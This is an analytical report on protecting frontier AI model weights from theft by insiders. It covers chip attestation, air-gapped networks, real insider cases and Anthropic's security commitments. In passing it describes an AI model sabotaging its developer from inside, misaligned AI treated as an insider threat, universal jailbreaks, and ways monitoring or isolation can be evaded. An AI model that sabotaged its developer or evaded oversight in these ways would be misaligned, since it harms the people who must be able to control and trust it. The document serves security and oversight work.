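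The draft applies the idea to AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run models. The process has five steps:

1. The accelerator records which firmware it started with and signs the record with a key protected by its hardware.
2. The system that holds the encrypted weights checks the signature. It sends them only to a genuine chip with approved firmware.
3. The accelerator blocks the host server from reading its protected memory, then decrypts the weights.
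4. It runs only signed code on them.
5. It encrypts the output before giving the host access again.

The signed record in the first two steps is called attestation. It lets the sender trust the chip without trusting the person who runs the server.

If that person is the threat, they can still switch the machine off. They could also copy the encrypted files from its disk to a personal bucket, but the copy would be useless without the key. The same protection works against a cloud provider's staff, so it could help a company that has to run its models in other firms' data centres.

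Confidential computing narrows the group of people a company has to trust from everyone who administers the servers to those who control the decryption keys and the code-signing process. It does little against an insider who can obtain a key or get harmful code signed, because that person's request passes the hardware's checks.

### What current accelerators lack

When the draft came out, no accelerator on the market fully met its requirements. The draft requires the accelerator itself to control memory isolation and code checks, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips both depend on a protected area of the host's main processor. Commercial designs are also not meant to stop physical attacks, which matters for insider risk because data centre technicians have physical access to the machines.

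Thiergart and colleagues identify a further gap, which they call composition attacks. A dishonest host could leak data by combining several chip operations that are each harmless and authorised. Checking signatures one by one doesn't prevent this.

The draft describes two remedies as promising. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's firmware accepts operations only in an approved order, and the host's main processor need not be trusted. The other remedy merges many small operations into larger fixed ones and verifies that these can't leak data, alone or together. A company could do that without a chipmaker's help, but its own engineers would have more work. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training, interpretability and the other jobs that need the weights.

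Software updates can't fill all these gaps, because chipmakers have to build some of the features into the silicon. Companies therefore need to ask for these features during the design phase, years before they install the chips. The draft also leaves open whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time.

### What isolation costs research

Isolation slows research, as its proponents acknowledge. In *Security*, a talk ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) warned that the extreme separation of information typical of secret US programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Government security clearances take too long for the industry, and many technical staff aren't US citizens. Moving engineers to remote data centres would also be extremely hard, because they don't want to go.

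The draft addresses part of this criticism by allowing engineers to work from a secure city office and most experimental code to run outside the enclaves without full human review. These concessions help interpretability researchers least because they need the weights for their work. If testing and signing each variation took one working day, a researcher who now tries ten in an afternoon would need two weeks.

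A company could shorten the wait by approving a general analysis tool once and letting researchers change its settings. But the more freely they can direct the tool, the harder it is for a reviewer to know what it might output, and the more important the hardware cap becomes.

The physical-media rule could prevent training across several sites. It exists because Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether long-distance links can withstand a state attacker, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they ask for evidence that might change it. A company defending only against its own employees could reasonably accept an encrypted link between two sites it controls, because the link doesn't lead to anyone else's storage.

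### Serving customers from an isolated network

A public chatbot needs a connection to its users, and the SL5 Network allows none. In 2025, Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a company could continue to run models at all at SL5, or whether everything would have to be closed. The draft allows internal use only, which doesn't suit a company that sells its best model to the public. Such a company could keep unreleased models on the isolated network and serve others from connected data centres, but it would have to move a model's weights off the isolated network to release it. The released copy would then depend on access limits, destination rules, caps and monitoring for protection. Isolation would still protect the training checkpoints and any models the company never releases.

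Anthropic said in 2025 that air-gapped networks may eventually be necessary for weights and "other key assets". It set no date and didn't explain how it would serve customers under such a restriction.

### Construction time and hidden connections

A company can't set up this network quickly in a crisis, because it has to find a site, build shielded rooms, order equipment and vet staff. The six-month target for switching on SL5 assumes that the company has already done most of this. In 2024, RAND said that adequate security might require much larger investments starting immediately. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

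According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building mock data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. The draft reports no trial of the complete design, so these prototypes should give a better idea of how much it would hinder research.

An air gap can also be incomplete without anyone realising. Data centres commonly have a separate management network, which administrators use to start, repair and update servers remotely. If it connects to the internet, the servers aren't isolated, even when their main network is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating this management network as one of the most sensitive systems in the building and isolating it where possible. A company still has to inspect its cables and equipment regularly, but checking for a connection that shouldn't exist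 is easier than judging whether thousands of permitted transfers are legitimate.

### The people who remain

Even with a perfect air gap, custodians can still enter the secure rooms, and somebody has to carry drives between enclaves. Encryption protects a drive that a courier loses or steals, as long as the courier can't get the key, so the company should give the drives and the keys to different people. Someone with a drive and someone with its key could still conspire, and a drive can carry a whole model past every network control.

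Besides its doubts about private vetting, the draft leaves several questions about these people and their workplace unanswered:

- How should a company screen foreign nationals to an equivalent standard?
- How closely can it monitor staff in places with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois?
- Does an enclave need its own rack, its own room or its own building?
- Is a facility secure enough if the company's own security chief certifies it?

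The original argument for isolation was that the people who run a control may misuse it, and that applies to isolation too. A chief who approves their own building could overlook a connection or allow one on purpose. Outside inspectors would reduce that risk, but they can't watch the custodians every day, so the company still has to notice when a custodian turns dishonest.

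## What known insider cases show about detection

Real cases should help show whether a company would notice a dishonest custodian in time. The most useful would be one in which an employee copied a leading AI developer's full checkpoint to outside cloud storage, but no such case was publicly known as of early December 2026.

Model weights have leaked, but through people outside the companies that made them. In early 2023, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024, the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. Both leaks became known because the files appeared on public websites. An insider who planned to sell a model or use it privately would have no reason to publish it.

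The lack of a public case still says something about how common these thefts are. A theft normally becomes public only if the company discovers it and somebody discloses it. If thefts are independent of each other:

chance of no public case = (1 − d × p)ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of thefts, *d* is the chance that the company discovers each one, and *p* is the chance that a discovered theft becomes public. If *d* and *p* are both 50%, the chance that four thefts all stay out of the public record is 32%. For 20 thefts, it is 0.3%. But if *p* is 10%, with *d* still at 50%, the chance for 20 thefts rises to 36%. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about a theft, so the lower disclosure rate is plausible. The lack of a public case is therefore decent evidence against very frequent theft, but it can't rule out a few thefts.

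The closest known cases involve documents, product files and recorded conversations.

### Google documents in a personal cloud account

According to trial evidence summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was a trusted employee with privileged access, and his route resembled the K.2 scenario.

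Google took about 19 months to discover the first uploads. According to the March 2024 indictment, the company noticed a later upload in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had made it because he wanted evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the material. At the end of that month, Google learned that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

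Google therefore had the records it needed but didn't find the evidence in them until an outside clue prompted it to look. The December alarm also worked, but Ding had a plausible explanation. The Justice Department says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, and the indictment dates his resignation to 26 December. That would put the download after his conversation with the investigator.

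A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that in August the judge overturned the espionage convictions but let the theft convictions stand. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), the judge found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gave 1 September as the sentencing date.

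Ding contested even the theft charges. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning workplace rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In his request for a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), he said the jury had found 97 of the 112 alleged trade secrets unproven.

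The judge and jury disagreed about Ding's purpose even after an 11-day trial, which is a good reason to pause a suspicious transfer before asking about motives.

### Allegations against departing employees

In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer who had worked on its Grok models. The complaint alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July, three days before he resigned, and that he had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI says it discovered the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of logs from software designed to prevent such transfers. A judge granted a temporary restraining order in early September, but such an order doesn't settle whether the allegations are true.

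If xAI's account is accurate, routine monitoring caught the copying without an outside tip, but detection took 17 days and the engineer had left by then. It was too late to prevent the copying, though the company could still sue him and demand the files back.

In October 2026, OpenAI made a similar accusation against one of its former employees, who had joined from Apple and returned there after six months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says Ex-Employee Sent Files Before Rejoining Apple* (2026) describes the court filings, in which OpenAI alleges that he sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts. The files allegedly included detailed images, manufacturing data and supplier information. OpenAI also alleges that he later gave a presentation about the product to senior Apple leaders, according to Reuters' *OpenAI employee who left for Apple took files about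 unreleased device* (2026).

OpenAI says he sent some of the files on 2 June, his last day. It told the court about them on 14 October, so discovery could have taken up to four and a half months, or longer for any files he sent earlier. The company learned of the transfers through a forensic investigation prompted by Apple's lawsuit against it over Apple's trade secrets, and might not have looked otherwise.

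Apple disputes the accusation. It said that as of 12 October it had been unable to find any confidential OpenAI information, and it objected that OpenAI had filed without notice. The court had made no findings when Bot Mutiny reported the filings. Apple's search is mainly evidence of whether OpenAI's information reached Apple. It is weaker evidence of whether the employee sent files to his personal accounts, which is the question that matters for detection.

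### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

A criminal case at OpenAI involves much more deliberate conduct, if the allegations are true. On 30 September 2026, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). It was wrapped in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan of installing it. He had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025 and had no authority to attend meetings in that room.

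OpenAI concluded that he had installed the device about two days before staff found it, but he may have been recording for up to a month before anyone noticed. Prosecutors said his personal computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to a court filing that CNBC quoted and Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) reproduced.

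Once OpenAI had a reason to look, it quickly added a camera to the room, which filmed Alfozan checking behind the television on 5 October. The FBI arrested him four days later. As in Ding's case, investigating a suspicion was much easier than noticing the conduct in the first place.

OpenAI said in mid-October that it had "no indications" that Alfozan had inappropriately accessed or exfiltrated model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The statement covers only what the company knew then about one employee. Prosecutors later alleged that he had also uploaded files to Dropbox, a cloud storage service, and photographed confidential files (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

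Alfozan's motive remains unclear. The judge who granted him bail in November said "there is no spy story that we’re talking about right now", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors then asked the court to return him to custody, citing his ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED reported on 3 December in *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

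Hiding an encrypted recorder is hard to explain as carelessness, so the case suggests that a leading developer can employ someone willing to plan and conceal a breach. The case is weak evidence that such a person would take model weights, and it doesn't show who would want them.

### Insiders at secure government agencies

Some insiders at intelligence agencies went undetected for far longer. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, June 2026) compares AI models used by governments with six human insiders. All six had legitimate access. Five had access to classified information, and the sixth ran San Francisco's city network.

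The paper notes that some human insiders, such as the senior FBI official Robert Hanssen, hid their actions for decades. He first sold secrets to Moscow in 1979, and the FBI arrested him in 2001. The FBI identified him from a file obtained from Russian intelligence, so the decisive clue came from outside its own monitoring.

Government vetting and separate networks also didn't stop Harold Martin, a contractor on the paper's list, from keeping classified papers and digital media at his home and in his vehicle.

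Pistillo and colleagues use the cases mainly to argue that AI models with privileged access need similar oversight. They recommend testing models for harmful behaviour before use, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. The paper doesn't measure how long agencies usually take to detect an insider, and its examples are famous partly because they went so badly. Hanssen's 22 years shows how long detection can take but may not be typical.

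### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the insider took | Time to discovery | What revealed it | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google documents | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and systems | About 19 months | A conference appearance, then old logs | Theft convictions stand; judge overturned espionage convictions |
| xAI files | Confidential files (alleged) | 17 days | Routine log review | Allegation in a lawsuit |
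| OpenAI device files | Over 100 product files (alleged) | Up to 4.5 months for the last files | Forensic work for another dispute | Apple disputes it |
| OpenAI recorder | Audio of meetings (alleged) | 2 days for the device; perhaps a month for the recordings | Staff found the device | Awaiting trial |
| FBI secrets | Classified intelligence | About 22 years | A file from Russian intelligence | Guilty plea |

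Routine monitoring provided the first clue in only one of the five cases, and that was after the employee had left. None of the discoveries would have come in time to stop someone from copying the weights over a fast link. If transfers were capped at 1 megabyte a second, though, copying 2 TB would take 23 days, so a discovery after 17 days, as at xAI, would have come just in time to stop the copy from finishing.

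But the cases are a poor test of monitoring for weights because the files were so small. Even at 1 megabyte a page, 2,000 pages come to about 2 gigabytes, a thousandth of the size of a trillion-parameter model's weights. Product files and recordings are also hard to distinguish from ordinary traffic. A checkpoint should stand out much more, except on a network link that already carries heavy release traffic.

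### Thefts and successes that stay hidden

The times in the table probably understate how long thefts go undetected, because they leave out thefts that nobody has discovered yet or ever will. Suppose companies discover half of all thefts within a month and the other half after three years. A researcher who looks only at thefts committed in the past year will see only those discovered within a month, so monitoring will look much better than it is.

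Court records also leave out many cases in which monitoring worked. If an alarm stops an upload after a few seconds, the company may quietly dismiss the employee or accept that it was a mistake. It has little reason to sue over files that never left. Lawsuits are more likely when someone has taken the files to a competitor, so the public cases make monitoring look less effective than a full count would.

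These two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies has the figures to say which is larger. The cases show that a company with good logs can fail to notice a theft for months, but not how often that happens or whether a detection system designed around model weights would do better.

### Exercises in which testers play an insider

Published exercises would provide much better evidence than known cases because the organisers know about every attempt, including those the monitoring misses. In a realistic exercise, a few employees who already have access to weights would copy a dummy checkpoint to a test account. Senior managers would approve the exercise in advance, but the people who review alarms wouldn't know about it.

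The company would record when the copying began, when the first alarm sounded, when a person or program stopped the transfer, and how much data had left by then. To test monitoring alone, it would also need to allow uploads to the test account, because a destination rule might otherwise block the transfer and the company would learn nothing about its alarms. A second set of tests with all controls on could show how well the controls work together.

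A few successful tests would prove little. If testers make *n* independent attempts and the company catches all of them, the highest miss rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 26% for ten attempts, 10% for 30, and 3% for 100. A company that ran one test a month would need two and a half years to reach 30. Running several a month would be faster, but reviewers might then start to expect them.

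Results would also depend on who plays the insider. An outside tester with a new account may explore the system clumsily and set off alarms that a long-serving engineer would not. Using engineers who normally work with checkpoints would make the test harder and more informative. The company should also publish the number of false alarms, since a detector that flags every transfer would catch every test.

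METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring shows that a company can let an outsider attack its defences and publish findings. But the test covered monitoring of AI agents, so it doesn't show how quickly Anthropic would notice an employee copying a checkpoint.

Companies could publish catch rates and response times without revealing the thresholds that trigger an alarm, and let an outside assessor check the details. They could also pool anonymous counts of real insider incidents, including attempts they stopped. The case for relying on monitoring would be much stronger if a large set of realistic tests showed that companies usually stop a copy before it finishes. If testers regularly finished copying before they were stopped, companies would have to rely on controls that don't depend on anyone noticing the theft.

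## Whether developers should promise to stop insiders who hold access

A company could reasonably promise to stop an employee who tries to copy a checkpoint if its controls had stopped a long series of realistic insider tests. Anthropic makes no such promise. Since May 2025, the threats covered by its Level 3 security standard have excluded sophisticated insiders, who have or can request access to systems that process weights, as the developer in the K.2 scenario does.

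Some people think developers should exclude insiders who hold access from their security promises, because a company should promise only what it can deliver. Critics reply that this leaves out the people best placed to take a model.

### How Anthropic's reasons changed

Anthropic's early, non-binding plans for the standard included several measures against insider threats. In October 2024, Anthropic said it would remove standing high-privilege access to weights and give researchers tools that don't expose the weights directly. It also planned to use fake weights as traps and have testers simulate insider threats.

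Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) puts sophisticated and state-compromised insiders out of scope in a footnote, but its main text still lists "internal employees" among the attackers the standard covers.

Anthropic gave a reason for each of the two dangers that call for the standard. The first is a model that helps people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. Anthropic thought this danger depended on many people having an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The second danger is a model that can do a junior AI researcher's job. Anthropic mainly feared that the AI would sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal weights.

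In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic kept the exclusion but gave a different reason, saying that defending against such people "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". In 2025 it had argued that the protection was unnecessary. Both can be true, but only the 2025 argument is a reason not to want the protection.

The exclusion was still there in August. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic said no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar. Its admission about itself is credible because it is unflattering, but its claim about rivals is weaker because it can't inspect their systems. The bar also covers both insiders and state hackers who exploit newly discovered flaws, so a developer could fail it and still be good at stopping its own staff.

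| Date | Insiders excluded | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Sophisticated and state-compromised | Theft by them would add little to the risk |
| February 2026 | Sophisticated | Anthropic's security isn't yet strong enough |
| August 2026 | Sophisticated | No frontier developer's security is strong enough |

### Promising controls instead of results

Anthropic's ten listed controls still apply to the people it excludes, but some hinder them much more than others. The K.2 developer would have to get past the block on outside storage, the second approver and the bandwidth cap. Anthropic also lets only approved software run on employees' devices, which makes it harder to use an unapproved transfer tool. Security keys, device checks and hourly logins do little to stop the developer, who has a genuine key and an approved laptop.

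Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to keep its practices in line with the protections its risk reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Anthropic has therefore promised to maintain a block on outside storage or disclose that it hasn't, but it has not promised that the block will stop any particular person.

A promise to have specific controls in place is easier to keep and to check than a promise to stop insiders from copying checkpoints. But controls can have gaps, and long-serving engineers are the people most likely to know where the gaps are. A company that promises to stop the copying has to look for those gaps itself.

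### The case for the exclusion

Under the 2025 policy, a broader promise could have been a heavy burden. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard for a model that needed it, it had to find an interim measure that gave the same protection or, failing that, delete the weights. If the standard had covered sophisticated insiders, Anthropic would have needed to show that it was highly protected against its own trusted engineers or withhold the model.

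Anthropic changed the standard in the same month that it first applied it, so a sceptic can fairly say that the company weakened the requirement just when it had to meet it. A supporter can reply that a company should correct a promise before relying on it, and that Anthropic published the change and its reasons.

Stronger protection also takes staff away from other security work. In May 2026, Anthropic postponed the first phase of its project on extreme security from mid-May to the end of September so that the same people could work on a long list of ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when powerful AI may arrive. By October it had built prototypes, mainly to measure how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, and had put less effort into the corresponding physical security.

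The SL5 draft concedes that private companies may need government help to vet staff. That is a good reason not to promise protection against every possible insider, but a much weaker reason not to promise protection against one developer uploading a checkpoint to a personal cloud storage bucket. Preventing that upload doesn't require an isolated network.

The 2025 argument about harm depends on thefts being rare, and that depends on how many people could carry one out. A thief who publishes the weights gives an unguarded model to everyone with suitable hardware, so a single theft can produce the large number of users that Anthropic was worried about. The first LLaMA model spread this way in 2023. Once other people have downloaded the weights, the company can't withdraw them, whereas it can fix a jailbreak in its own service.

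### Whether cloud partners' staff are insiders

In November 2025, a critic outside Anthropic argued publicly that the company had made a promise it probably couldn't keep. Its policy promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams, with exceptions for state programmes that target Anthropic and for about ten other groups with similar resources. But Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a team to take the weights, the team could physically reach the machines, and the critic thought it could probably extract the weights. The critic considered such an order unlikely but argued that the promise covered it.

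Anthropic staff replied that the standard applied in partners' data centres without exception. They also said that the May 2025 exclusion covered the critic's scenario, because people with access at a partner are insiders too. Another participant defended the cloud companies, pointing out that Amazon designs its servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data. The critic answered that such designs don't yet stop someone with unlimited access to the hardware. The SL5 draft partly supports this answer, noting that commercial AI chips aren't meant to stop physical attacks.

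Part of the disagreement came from the word "access". One Anthropic participant took "sophisticated insider" to mean someone authorised to read the weights. The written definition refers to access to systems that process weights, which could include a technician who services the machines but has no permission to read anything on them.

The difference could be large. The critic had expected the exclusion to cover 50 to 100 people and estimated that Anthropic's reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000. The Anthropic participant doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. The effect on risk follows from a simple formula:

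chance of at least one attempt in a year = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each person with access independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attempting a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year is about 1% for 100 people and 22% for 2,500. The 1 in 10,000 rate is only an illustration, but the comparison shows why "a small number of employees" should be given as a figure.

The critic's reading is the more natural one. The 2025 policy treats partners' data centres as a separate subject and requires Anthropic to document how models there meet the standard. Most readers would also assume that protection against corporate espionage includes espionage by a competitor that owns the servers. Anthropic's reading does have some support from CISA's definition of an insider threat, which covers anyone who might misuse authorised access to an organisation.

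An Anthropic participant promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. The February 2026 risk report repeated the definition almost word for word, and Anthropic again listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against. Neither passage makes clear whether a partner's staff count as insiders.

### Outsiders who use an insider's account

Anthropic's standard covers criminal hackers, even when they work through an engineer's laptop. Anthropic has therefore already promised strong protection against an outsider who has a valid login with permission to read checkpoints. The storage service can't reliably distinguish that outsider from the engineer, so most controls that would stop the outsider would also hinder an engineer trying to steal checkpoints.

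This weakens the argument from cost, because Anthropic has to do much of the work anyway. An employee still has some advantages over the stranger. They know which checkpoint matters, can invent a believable reason for needing it, and can walk into the building. Protecting against employees therefore costs extra, but a company shouldn't attribute the whole cost of defending those accounts to including insiders.

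### Anthropic's recommendation for more capable models

In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry once AI can replace a company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress. Developers should then make a strong case that "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", including the chief executive, won't gain a significant ability to cause a catastrophe. The standard also covers misuse of a model inside the company, which copying controls wouldn't prevent.

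At the same threshold, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, so that stolen weights don't help even well-resourced attackers. The 2025 policy already required protection against theft by states for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. One of its reasons for the exclusion was that the dangers of automated research generally didn't depend on theft. That reasoning applied only to models at the level of a junior researcher, so it may not hold as models improve.

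Anthropic won't commit to the recommendation on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It does make two conditional promises about models past the threshold:

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it can make the strong case.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can.

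Both conditions depend on what Anthropic knows about its rivals, and it concedes that it often won't know enough. The conditions could still matter soon, because Anthropic considers it plausible that its models will reach the threshold as early as the start of 2027. Its published plans for that point include the "eyes on everything" monitoring but no equivalent promise to stop insiders.

According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company expects weight theft to become more attractive as it closes other ways to obtain its models' abilities, such as training a copy on their replies. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) objected that Anthropic still used only its Level 3 protections while holding an internal model more capable than those it had released. Thezvi considered the possible theft of that model extremely bad.

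### Other frameworks and legal duties

Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's security levels instead of listing the people it excludes. The September 2025 version recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, and SL3 or higher for models that could greatly speed up AI research. RAND's protection against insiders begins at SL3, so the SL2 recommendation largely leaves insiders out, but readers have to know RAND's scale to see this.

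The law is less explicit about which attackers companies may leave out of their security goals. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, as Anthropic has, must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code also calls for background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

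California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law doesn't exempt employees who already have access, but it doesn't set a required level of protection. It prohibits materially false statements about whether a company is following its framework, so a specific promise carries more legal risk than a vague one. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against promising to stop insiders, even if the engineers thought they could.

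SB 53 also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. A theft of weights qualifies when it leads to death or injury, so a company that discovered a secret copy of its weights in an employee's cloud storage might not have to report it under that provision.

Anthropic's exclusion doesn't by itself show that the company fails to meet either set of rules. Anthropic says it uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond its policy, so anyone judging its legal position would need to read those documents too.

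### What outsiders and employees can see

A security promise is hard to assess without evidence, but some of that evidence would help a thief. For example, a list of approved exceptions to the storage block would show where the block doesn't apply. In February 2026, Anthropic withheld part of its description of second approvals. In August, it also hid the caveats on six of its ten controls, so public readers can't tell whether any of those caveats matters to the K.2 scenario.

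Secrecy works less well against insiders because they see more than the public does. Anthropic shares the full version of its safety roadmap with every full-time employee, although it redacts the public version partly to avoid informing attackers. Open discussion inside the company is useful because staff can object if the public version is misleading, but it also lets some employees read about weaknesses that are hidden from outside experts.

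Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has required it to share fully unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Other staff still receive a lightly redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is sensitive enough to need tighter control as the company grows.

Independent reviewers could examine the details without publishing them. Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a risk report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has redactions that hide important information. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see almost everything and publish their conclusions, including whether the redactions were reasonable. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, can also request a review. According to thezvi, it hadn't done so for the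 August report.

Even a full review might not test insider controls well. Under the policy, reviewers should have experience evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is a different skill from auditing cloud permissions. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its protections work. The 2025 standard came closer by requiring independent checks of the threat analysis, sample audits of controls and tests by expert attackers. But it required Anthropic to share the findings only with its own management, and it did not cover sophisticated insiders.

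A company could also report exceptions, failed tests and attempted thefts confidentially to a regulator, which would then publish a general verdict. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that frontier developers show how they have reduced catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with power to act on them. It also plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.

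A regulator could compare companies and notice weaknesses that several of them share. But its files would become a valuable target, so it should collect test results and summaries of gaps rather than complete network designs. The public would also have to trust the regulator's judgement, which is easier if it publishes its test scenario and how many companies passed.

### A promise an auditor could test

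The term "sophisticated insider" covers some people who are much harder to stop than others. A company could group these insiders by what they can do and make a separate promise about each group.

| Insider | Main protection needed | How reasonable a promise is now |
|---|---|---|
| One person who can read weights | Destination rules, a bandwidth cap and blocked internet access | Reasonable, if tests support it |
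| One person who can also change the controls | Separate duties, a second approver and protected logs | Harder, but possible for a careful company |
| Several people working together, or a state's recruit | Isolation, close vetting and physical searches | Premature for most companies |

For the first row, a company could promise that no employee, contractor or cloud partner's worker acting alone can use ordinary work access to send a complete set of weights to storage the company doesn't control. This wording specifies the people, their access and the result. It also makes clear that cloud partners' workers are covered, which Anthropic's definition leaves open.

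An auditor could test the promise by having engineers try to copy a dummy checkpoint. The auditor should choose the engineers and the starting points, because the company may otherwise test only the routes it has already closed. Some attempts should start in a partner's data centre and on the fast links that carry approved releases. The auditor should keep any successful routes confidential until the company has closed them.

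Such an audit would also test the two reasons for the exclusion. If several developers regularly stopped every attempt in the first row, it would be hard to argue that protection against all sophisticated insiders is unachievable. If well-funded companies kept failing, Anthropic's caution would look justified, and developers would have a strong reason to keep their most dangerous models off any network that can connect to outside storage.
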